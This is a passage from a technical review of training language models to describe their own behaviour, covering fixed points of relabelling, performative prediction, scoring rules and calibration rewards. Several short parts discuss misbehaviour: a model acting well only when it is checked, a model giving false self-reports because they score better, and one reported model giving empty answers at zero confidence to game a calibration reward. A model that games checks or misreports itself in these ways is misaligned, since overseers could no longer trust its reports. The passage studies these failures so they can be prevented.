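where λ sets how much consistency counts. For a self-report, φ compares the model's description of itself with its behaviour on examples. Judging whether two outputs agree is usually easier than writing the right output, so the model itself can often act as the judge. This doesn't extend to reports about knowledge, where someone still has to supply the correct answers.

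Pres and colleagues expect the two directions to support each other, because well-behaved models should be easier to explain and explainable models easier to control. The Self-CTRL results only partly support this. Training behaviour alone made the rules less useful for prediction. Training both sides together gave most of both benefits: the model made 91% of the refusals that the rules implied and had a HarmBench failure rate of 3.5%. On each measure, however, the best result came from training one side alone.

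In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2026) wants a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour and also wants a change in either to cause a change in the other. For example, a medical model might let a user's guess sway its diagnosis. If developers train it to rely on clinical evidence, it should start describing itself that way. If they instead train it to say "I base my diagnoses only on clinically relevant symptoms", it should stop deferring to users. Developers could then discover unintended effects of training by asking the model about them, and correct its behaviour by correcting its description. Li accepts an objection from Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, that training might disrupt the mechanism that produces the reports and so break the link this proposal depends on. One possible answer is to train only weights that play no part in self-description.

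Li wants a model's descriptions of itself to affect its behaviour, but this would make self-report labels harder to collect because they could become outdated during training. Li says developers could relabel continuously during training, relabel at intervals, or keep the old labels "and hope behavior doesn't shift too dramatically". Labelling mistakes also become more serious as descriptions affect behaviour more strongly. A developer who wrongly records that a model defers to users might teach it to defer.

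Pres and colleagues concede that a model could satisfy the consistency objective through a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing well-behaved whenever someone is checking. Strong pressure to be consistent might also encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might disclose an intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to maintain as the checks cover more situations. But the score counts only the behaviour that the checks sample, so bad behaviour elsewhere does not lower it.

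### Fixed points

Training a model to report on its behaviour can change that behaviour, so each new round of training can leave the reports out of date again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a "fixed-point problem". They suggest letting the model look up a record of its past behaviour instead of training it to report. That record would also need updating whenever the model changed.

A little algebra shows when repeated rounds would settle. Let r be the share of borderline requests that a model learns to say it refuses, and let a(r) be the share it actually refuses after that training. A *fixed point* is a value of r with

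a(r) = r

where training the model to give the report leaves the report true. *Relabelling* means measuring the model again and replacing the old labels. If each round trains the model fully on the latest measurement, the labels follow r_{t+1} = a(r_t), where t counts the rounds. The curves that follow are invented illustrations, not measurements of any model.

Suppose the model refuses 30% of the requests before training and a(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, so that every extra point of reported refusal adds half a point of actual refusal. After the model learns to report 0.3, it refuses 0.45. After it learns to report 0.45, it refuses 0.525. The refusal rate approaches 0.6, and the gap between report and behaviour halves each round. After four relabellings, the gap is less than one percentage point. The report is then almost right, but training has nearly doubled the refusal rate, which the developer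 only wanted to describe.

Now suppose a(r) = 0.9 − 1.2r, so that reporting more refusals makes the model refuse less. There is still a fixed point, at 0.9 / 2.2 ≈ 0.409. Relabelling doesn't reach it, because each new label overshoots it by more than the last. The developer can prevent this by moving the label only halfway to the new measurement each time.

| Relabellings | a(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r | a(r) = 0.9 − 1.2r | a(r) = 0.9 − 1.2r, moving half-way |
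|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.540 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.252 | 0.409 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.598 | 0.409 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.183 | 0.409 |

If the full steps continue, the labels swing further until the refusal rate hits zero, and after that they alternate between 0 and 0.9.

The slope of the line explains the difference. Write s for the slope and r* for the fixed point. For a straight line,

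a(r) − r* = s × (r − r*)

so each full relabelling multiplies the distance from the fixed point by s. The distance shrinks if s lies between −1 and 1. Moving only a fraction η of the way replaces s with 1 − η(1 − s). With s = −1.2 and η = 0.5, this is −0.1, which is why the half-way labels settle so fast. When s is greater than 1, however, the new multiplier is also greater than 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps only slow the movement away from the fixed point.

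If a(r) = r everywhere, the slope is exactly 1 and the model always does what it says. Its reports are then always accurate, and every label comes true, even those the developer measured wrongly. But the reports can't be used to learn how the model behaved before.

Curves can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run and readers withdraw their money in response. Their curve is

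a(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, but 1.225 at 0.6. Repeated updating from 0.55 therefore ends at 0.1, while updating from 0.65 ends at 0.9. If a model's refusals followed this curve, a ten-point error in the first measurement could decide whether it ended up refusing almost nothing or almost everything. Its reports would be accurate in both cases.

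There may also be no fixed point. For example, a model trained to say "I will refuse" might comply, while one trained to say "I will comply" might refuse. Every new label would then be false by the time the model had learned it, and a yes/no report allows no intermediate answer.

Reporting a probability solves this if the behaviour changes gradually with the report. If a(r) = 1 − r, for example, a report of 0.5 is true. More generally, if a(r) has no jumps and both r and a(r) lie between 0 and 1, then a(r) must equal r for some r. A model that always refuses when it reports less than 0.5 and never refuses otherwise has a jump, and it still has no fixed point. Setting each new label half-way between the model's last report and its measured refusal rate would make the labels alternate between values near one third and two thirds.

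Reaching a fixed point doesn't make a report useful. In the Self-CTRL experiments, Pres and colleagues found that models drifted towards saying they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which may be true but doesn't help anyone predict what they will refuse. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is also perfectly consistent. To prevent such outcomes, the researchers asked the models for specific criteria, mixed in ordinary training examples whenever they changed the behaviour, and rewarded the model for engaging with requests that its rule didn't exclude. These measures can't make up for a lack of variety in the data. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one, and explanation training did little to make its refusals predictable.

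### Does repeated retraining settle down?

A real model gives thousands of reports at once, and learning one may change the behaviour that another describes. A single slope can't capture these interactions. Research on *performative prediction*, where predictions influence what they predict, offers a more general condition. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant will default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

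Let θ be the weights of a predictor, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using it. For self-reports, D(θ) consists of questions paired with labels measured on the model with weights θ. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* as the predictor's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A predictor is *performatively optimal* if no other has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other predictor does better on the data that it brings about itself:

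θ_stable minimises, over θ, the average loss of θ on data from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable predictor on fresh data leaves it unchanged, so a stable point is a fixed point of retraining. It need not be optimal, because another predictor might lead to data that are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one, using a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the forecast is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable value of θ is μ / (1 − ε), and the value that minimises squared error is μ / (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared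 error is still lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable. A developer who wants true self-reports should therefore aim for stability, because minimising error rewards changing the behaviour to make it easier to predict.

Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if three conditions hold, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out:

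- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl with a single lowest point.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth, which means that β limits how fast its gradient changes when the weights or the data change.
- The data are ε-sensitive, which means that moving the weights by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The measure for distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other.

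If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point. The ratio εβ/γ corresponds to the slope s, since it bounds the fraction of the distance to the stable point that remains after each round. In the coin example the ratio is ε, and retraining from a forecast of 70% gives 74%, then 74.8%, approaching 75%.

Even under these conditions, the stable point can have the highest performative risk of all. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. The coin behaves the same way if we set μ to 0 and raise ε to 0.6. Retraining settles on a forecast of 50%, which is exactly right, but every other forecast has a lower average error because it pushes the coin away from an even chance. The risk is high at the stable point because the coin is hard to predict there. Such a point could still be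 acceptable for a self-report, since the report would be true and the behaviour uncertain.

Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. If we swap two units in a hidden layer together with their connections, the weights change but the outputs stay the same. The loss therefore has several lowest points, while a strongly convex loss has only one. No positive γ applies to the whole network, so the condition ε < γ/β can't hold. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that relabelling a language model will settle, though it still might. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge when any one of the conditions is missing.

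*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids the difficulty by defining stability through a network's predictions instead of its weights, so swapping two units makes no difference. This definition assumes that the data depend only on the predictions. That is reasonable for a bank, whose customers respond to the interest rate, not the weights behind it. It is harder to accept for self-reports, because two versions of a model can make the same statements about themselves but behave differently.

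### When a false report scores better

Developers often train models to state probabilities using a *proper scoring rule*, a reward, such as negative squared error, whose expected value is highest when the model states the true probability. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy made this assumption explicit, and most later work has relied on it.

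Oesterheld and colleagues study an expert who knows how each possible report would change the outcome and picks the one with the highest expected score. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true probability gets the highest expected score when reports don't affect outcomes), there is a situation in which the only accurate report doesn't score best. This can happen even when reports influence outcomes weakly, meaning that the curve linking them has a slope below 1. They also show that if this curve is smooth and chosen at random from a suitably broad range, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly accurate, apart from reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

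The invented curve a(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r shows how this works. If a model reports r and refuses with probability a, the expected squared error is

a(1 − a) + (a − r)²

The term a(1 − a) is the error that remains because refusals are uncertain, and (a − r)² is the error added by stating the wrong probability. Replacing a with 0.3 + 0.5r reduces the expression to 0.3 − 0.1r, which falls as r rises. The honest report of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24. A report of 1 lowers this to 0.20, even though the model then refuses only 80% of the time. Choosing the report with the best score therefore leads the model to report 100%, which is false, whereas repeated relabelling on this curve leads to the accurate report of 60%.

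Training can move a model away from an honest report even if it starts with one. Moving the report from an accurate 0.60 to 0.61 raises the refusal rate to 0.605. The report is now wrong by half a percentage point, which adds only 0.000025 to the expected error, while the slightly more predictable refusals reduce it by about 0.001, or forty times as much. Under a proper scoring rule, the penalty for a very small inaccuracy is so slight that almost any gain in predictability can outweigh it.

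When several honest reports are possible, some also score better than others. On the bank-run curve, squared error is lower at 0.1 and 0.9 than at 0.6 because outcomes are more certain there. A model rewarded for low squared error would do better by nearly always refusing or nearly always complying than by refusing 60% of the time, even if it described itself accurately in all three cases.

The errors can be large enough to matter. Oesterheld and colleagues ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, choosing at random how the report influenced them, and found that the best-scoring report was an average distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities. These were toy settings, and the theory assumes an expert who knows the effect of every report. Whether a language model would learn to give such false reports depends on whether its reward gives it credit for the changes in its behaviour.

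Better scoring rules help only in some cases. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating a yes/no outcome, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in the same theoretical model. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when there are two outcomes and a known limit on the report's influence, some proper scoring rule brings the report with the highest expected score arbitrarily close to the truth. However, such a rule might penalize an error near two thirds enormously and the same error near one half hardly at all, so a model could learn to report some probabilities much more accurately than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. A developer might therefore be able to design a rule for reports about whether a model will refuse, but not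 for reports about which of four options it will choose.

A more general approach is to change how the model learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring the outcome, holding it fixed while choosing the report that scores best against it, and then measuring again. If this procedure converges, the final report is accurate. When more than one report would be accurate, the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches, even if another would score better. For a language model, this means treating each new measurement of its behaviour as fixed and adjusting only the report. Training the report may still change the behaviour, because both depend on the same weights, but training no longer rewards the model for becoming easier to predict.

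## How often must the labels be measured again?

A developer can keep self-report labels up to date by alternating between measuring the model and training it. Written as an algorithm, relabelling works like this:

1. Run the current model on every question n times and record the share of correct answers, or of refusals if the reports are about refusing.
2. Turn each share into a label.
3. Train the self-reports on these labels for k steps.
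4. Measure the new model with the same questions, number of samples and scoring rule.
5. Replace each old label, or move it a fraction η of the way to the new measurement.
6. Return to step 3, unless the labels have stopped changing.

Whether the labels ever stop changing depends on how strongly the reports influence the behaviour, as the previous section explained. Even if they do stop, the finished model has learned from labels that describe an earlier version. If training lasts 1,000 steps and the developer measures every 100, the last labels used in training come from step 900. Suppose 0.01% of the labels become false at each step. About 1% will be false when training ends, compared with 10% if the developer had measured only at the start. Halving the interval halves this share but doubles the number of measurements. Measuring once more at the end shows how many reports are wrong, but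 correcting them takes more training, during which more labels can become false.

Over a full pass through the data, measuring labels before every step takes no more answers than measuring them all at the start, because the developer can measure only the small batch of questions each step uses. Switching between training and answering does take extra time. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which it orders by how hard the model finds them. Because difficulty shifts as the model learns, the method estimates it again with the updated model, but only for the next batch. For self-reports, measuring each batch just before training on it would make every label fresh when the model learns it. Labels measured at the start of the last pass would be almost a full pass old by the end. Guo and colleagues went further and regenerated labels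 at every step, in an experiment that deliberately made some of them false.

The option that requires the least measurement is to finish all other training, measure the labels once, and train the self-reports last. Only the self-report training can then make the labels stale. This order worked well in the main comparison by Fu and colleagues, but it may not undo all the damage from earlier training. In their separate runs with exact matching, judgment training after fact training gave a lower AUROC than judgment training alone in all six Qwen models, for example 0.833 against 0.855 for the 7B model. The two versions of each model knew different facts, so the comparison is only rough.

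### Keeping, replacing or mixing old labels

Discarding old labels may seem wasteful. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, keeps them all. The method comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and trains a learner to imitate an expert, such as a human driver. A learner that has seen only good driving has no examples of what to do when a small mistake takes it to the edge of the road. DAgger lets the learner drive, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It adds the new examples to the old ones and trains the next learner on all of them:

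D ← D ∪ { (s, π\*(s)) for every state s that learner i visited }

Here D is the collected data and π\* is the expert. The expert can also choose some of the actions while the learner collects data.

DAgger can keep old examples because the expert doesn't change. If steering left was right in some situation in round one, it is still right in round ten. In relabelling, the labels come from the model, which changes between rounds even if the questions don't. Round i adds pairs (q, Y_θi(q)), so the same question can have the label 0 in one round and 1 in the next. If a model learns an answer just before the last of ten measurements, the pooled data contain nine labels of 0 and one of 1 for that question, and the model learns to report a 10% chance of answering it correctly when it now gets it right. DAgger is therefore a good guide to choosing new questions, but not to handling old labels.

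Target networks in deep Q-learning are a closer match, because there the labels do move. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if an agent takes action a in state s. Unless the episode ends, the target for this estimate is

y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The network thus learns partly from its own estimates. If those estimates came from the current weights, the target would move at every step. *Distributed Deep Q-Learning* (2015) explains why this is dangerous: an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises it for the next state too, which raises the target again. The remedy is to compute y with an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, and to replace that copy with the current weights every C steps. In the words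 of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the target becomes "piecewise stationary".

Relabelling in rounds has the same structure, with θ⁻ as the weights at the last measurement, but the reasons for the delay differ. In Q-learning, computing a new target takes only one run of the network, so developers accept the delay for stability. A new self-report label takes many answers, so developers usually delay because of the computation required. If learning a report also changes the behaviour, stability is a second reason to keep the labels fixed. Delay doesn't always help, even in Q-learning. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tried copying the weights every 4, 64 or 256 updates and found that target networks made ordinary Q-learning worse on its test problems.

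Some Q-learning systems update the copy gradually. In Polyak averaging, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, each update sets θ⁻ to ρθ⁻ + (1 − ρ)θ, with ρ close to 1. Labels can be averaged in a similar way, by moving each one a fraction η of the way to its new measurement. This makes the labels steadier, but they lag behind the model. If the model's success rate on a question jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, and η is 0.5, the label goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725.

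The reward r also ties each target to something outside the network. For self-report labels, an answer key or a record of what the model did provides that tie. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested an image generator without one. The generator trained for five rounds of 2,000 steps on rewards from its own verifier, the part that judges its images. Between rounds, the verifier was refreshed by training on new images that it had labeled itself. Its agreement with an external panel (rank correlation) peaked at 0.50 after the first refresh but at only 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round. These were image models, but the result suggests that asking a language model to update its own labels is no substitute for running it and checking the answers.

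### Telling change from noise

Every measurement from a limited number of samples is partly luck. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), a study of training problems of increasing difficulty, therefore distinguishes a model's true success rate on a problem at a given point in training from the estimate that a few sampled responses provide. If the true rate is p and the model answers n times, the standard error of the estimate is

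√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 20 answers and p = 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.11. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 0.16. Even if training leaves the model's true rate on a question at exactly 0.5, two such measurements will differ by at least 0.2 about 27% of the time.

A cut-off makes this worse because one lucky answer can flip the label. The table gives the chance that two measurements of an unchanged model produce different labels when the cut-off is at least three correct answers in five, and when it is at least ten in twenty.

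| True success rate | Label flips, 3 of 5 needed | Label flips, 10 of 20 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 2% | below 0.1% |

More samples help a lot when the model's true rate of correct answers is 0.7, but hardly at all when it is 0.5, which is the cut-off. Training on the measured share of correct answers avoids this problem, because one extra correct answer in 20 then changes the label by only 0.05. *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025) compares these two kinds of label for models that answer questions about images, and notes that changing a hard cut-off later means training again.

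Mixing old and new measurements also reduces noise, though it causes the lag described above. If the true rate stays the same and η is 0.5, the standard error of the label eventually falls from 0.11 to about 0.065, as if each round had used 60 answers per question.

Estimates from a given number of samples can be less precise than they appear. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) reports that estimates from 64 attempts fell within 0.05 of the estimate from 128 attempts more than 90% of the time. But the 64 were drawn from the same 128, so the two estimates shared much of their sampling error. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.5, an estimate from 64 independent attempts falls within 0.05 of the true rate only about 60% of the time.

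Fu and colleagues avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Repeating the measurement on the same weights should then give the same result, but a tiny change in the weights can still flip the answer if two tokens are almost equally probable. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) retrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with a different random seed and compared the two versions on an exam. In four such comparisons, average accuracy agreed, but on 90 to 144 items only one of the two versions was right. A developer therefore can't safely take labels from a sister model, even one with the same training data and the same average score.

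Labels based on sampled answers will never stop changing entirely. A developer can find the noise level by measuring the same weights twice and counting how many labels differ. Once the changes between rounds fall to about that number, the developer can stop, because further rounds would mostly measure noise. The same count helps set the interval between measurements. If 4% of labels flip when the weights haven't changed, there is little point in measuring so often that only 0.1% become stale in between.

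### What relabelling costs

Measuring 50,000 questions with 20 samples each takes 1 million answers, so ten rounds take 10 million. If each is a short factual answer of 20 tokens, the model has to generate 200 million tokens. Worked mathematics solutions of 1,000 tokens would bring this to 10 billion. The answers also need marking. Fu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, which would mean another 10 million judgments here. Using one greedy answer per question would reduce the total for ten rounds to 500,000, but would record only whether that answer was right.

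Labels near a cut-off are the most likely to flip, so a developer can measure those more often. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 questions start with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Measuring all 50,000 in the first round and only these 10,000 in the other nine takes 2.8 million answers. Adding a random check of 1,000 other questions in each of those nine rounds brings the total to just under 3 million. The random check can catch questions far from the cut-off, because a model that learns new facts can go from never answering a question correctly to always answering it correctly between two rounds. After a knowledge update, the developer should also measure the questions that the update was meant to affect.

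Another way to reduce sampling is to take five answers first and continue to 20 only if they differ. This works well for questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But a question with a true rate of 0.5 produces five identical results about 6% of the time.

When a model is learning to answer questions by reinforcement learning, its training attempts already provide measurements. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of the success rate on each question and updates it with a single new attempt. Before each update, it reduces the weight of earlier results by the factor

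2^(−D / D_half)

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed since it last tried the question. If the model has changed by D_half, old results count half as much; if it has changed by twice that, they count a quarter. This ties forgetting to how far the model has moved, which is a better guide to staleness than the number of training steps. Self-report training produces reports instead of answers, so there a developer would have to pay for the attempts separately.

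### A test in which refreshing did not help

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether refreshing labels is worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B to predict how likely an edit to a prompt was to change the model's answer. They normally measured the labels once, on the original model. In the refreshed runs, they paused training every 30, 62 or 125 steps, ran the current model on 100 or 1,000 of the training examples, and replaced those examples' labels with the new measurements.

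In the best format for supervised fine-tuning, the training examples gave the model's answers with and without the edit before giving the probability. This format reached an AUROC of 0.731 without refreshing the labels. The refreshed runs scored between 0.718 and 0.725 and took 25% to 60% longer. When the training examples contained only the probability, the refreshed runs scored between 0.633 and 0.693, compared with 0.667 without refreshing. The best refreshed run was 0.026 higher, but still below the 0.708 that the same format averaged without refreshing over five seeds in another comparison.

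Zeng and colleagues conclude that about 250 steps of adapter training changed the model's responses too little for new labels to matter. This is plausible, but most of the refreshes were also small. The training set held roughly 17,000 examples, so replacing 100 labels every 125 steps would have updated only about 1% of the labels by the end of the second pass, when most of the runs did best. The heaviest schedule, which replaced 1,000 labels every 30 steps, could have updated almost half. With the longer format, the run on this schedule ran out of time. With the shorter format, it gave the best result of any run with refreshed labels.

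Refreshing the labels appeared to harm reinforcement learning. AUROC was 0.700 without refreshing and between 0.506 and 0.665 with it, and refreshing 500 examples at a time was worse than refreshing 100. But the validation questions came from the data that the original model had labelled. If those labels stayed fixed, the test would have penalised a model for correctly reporting that its behaviour had changed. The researchers' wider benchmark is a fairer comparison because it scores each trained model against its own current behaviour. A score of 0 means no better than a simple guess based on the model's overall tendencies. Reinforcement learning scored effectively the same without refreshing (0.037) as with it (0.039). Supervised fine-tuning scored −0.069 without refreshing and −0.105 with it, mainly because these models often produced gibberish on unfamiliar kinds of question, which new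 labels can't fix.

### Three updates in a row

Fact training changes a model's answers much more, and in that case the reports did become outdated. Fu and colleagues split 5,000 trivia questions into three sets and taught them to Qwen2.5-7B one after another. Each round started from the previous round's model and corrected the wrong parts of that model's answers. After the first round, the researchers trained an adapter to judge whether the model could answer a question. They then froze one copy of the adapter and retrained another after each later round, using labels from several stages of the latest update. They tested both copies on the same 1,000 held-out questions.

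| Round | Held-out accuracy | AUROC, frozen adapter | AUROC, retrained adapter | Illusion rate, frozen | Illusion rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

The frozen adapter's AUROC fell by about 0.022 per round, while the retrained adapter's stayed close to 0.80. The final gap of 0.043 comes from a single series of updates, but it is large compared with the 0.009 standard deviation in AUROC across four independent runs of similar training on the full set of questions.

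Training raised the model's accuracy on each new set of questions from between 57.5% and 67.6% to at least 93.8%. Its accuracy on held-out questions, however, stayed below the original model's 67.2% in every round. The retrained adapter therefore kept the reports useful without making the model better at answering other questions. Because held-out accuracy barely changed, a developer who tracked only that number would not have known that the frozen adapter was getting worse.

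The illusion rates changed much faster than AUROC. In the third round, the model got 339 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The frozen adapter answered "yes" to about 255 of these, and the retrained one to about 66. Part of this difference comes from the adapters' thresholds for answering "yes". The retrained adapter's AUROC was the same in rounds one and three, but its illusion rate fell by more than half, so it probably answered "yes" less readily overall and also rejected more questions that the model could answer.

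The cut-off thus seems to go out of date sooner than the ranking. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single update, when they tested one fixed adapter on successive versions of the model. Its AUROC stayed above 0.80, but omissions were more common in versions near the original model, and illusions became more common on held-out questions in later versions. Resetting a cut-off takes far less data than retraining the reports. Sampling 20 answers to each of 500 questions would produce 10,000 answers, 1% of the number in a full measurement of 50,000 questions. A developer could do this after every update, use the same answers to check AUROC, and repeat the full measurement only when the ranking has become less accurate.

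## Does scoring each report against a fresh answer remove the delay?

Relabelling replaces old labels, but the model still trains on stored ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need stored labels. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a checker marks the answer, and the mark immediately determines the reward. When the question comes up again, the model gives a new answer and receives a new mark. This training is *on-policy*, meaning it uses outputs that the model being trained has just produced.

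The main example is RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. One training step works like this:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence c between 0 and 1.
3. A checker compares the answer with the known solution and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
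4. The reward is z − (c − z)².
5. The model does this 32 times for each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Here is how the rewards would look for four responses to the same question:

| Answer | Confidence | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.61 |
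| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.04 |

The confident mistake is penalised the most. One reward covers the whole response, so the cautious mistake also becomes less likely, even though its confidence was reasonable. This adds noise to what the model learns about confidence, but over many samples the noise doesn't favour any particular confidence value, because z is the same whichever value follows a given answer.

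Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its mark can't become stale. But training changes how often the model is right. If its success rate on some type of question rises from 30% to 70%, a stated confidence of 0.3 that used to be accurate is now too low. Scoring against newly marked answers starts to penalise that report without anyone having to notice the change.

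### Why the reward favours accuracy and honesty

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. With probability p the reward is 1 − (1 − c)², and otherwise it is −c². The expected reward is therefore

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when c = p and negative otherwise, so the model's expected score is highest when it reports its true chance of success. That score is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, reporting those chances accurately gives an expected score of 0.36 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Reporting 90% for the first would lower its expected score to 0.27.

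The separate reward for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward is

−p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

At p = 0.6, the model's best expected score is −0.24. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, it scores 0. Squared error favours predictable outcomes, as in the earlier example of refusals, and a model can make its answers perfectly predictable by always getting them wrong.

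Damani and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on the calibration reward alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy fell to 0%.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For 20,000 training questions, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, science and trivia.

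The table includes *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An ECE of 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
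| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR corrected the level of confidence with almost no loss of accuracy, but it was less successful at telling right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the correctness-trained model gave to the words of its answer had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than RLCR's confidence, although that probability would have been far too high as a stated confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

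In mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as the separate judge, but its AUROC was 0.67 against the judge's 0.78. A short warm-up on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

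The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the written analysis for a smaller part. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

It is harder to say whether fresh answers help. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise well partly because the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve. In one comparison that fits this idea, they took a model that had finished its correctness training and trained only its analysis and confidence, so its answers were less likely to change. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53. But they also offer other explanations, such as that the finished model's outputs had become less varied and so gave it less to learn from. A direct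 test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would use fresh marks and the other would use marks stored at the beginning.

### Training the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) is designed for developers who are satisfied with a model's answers and want to change only its confidence. The model first answers a question, and training then treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence, c, that follows. The reward is ln(c) if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, with c kept slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This is also a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the probability that the answer is right.

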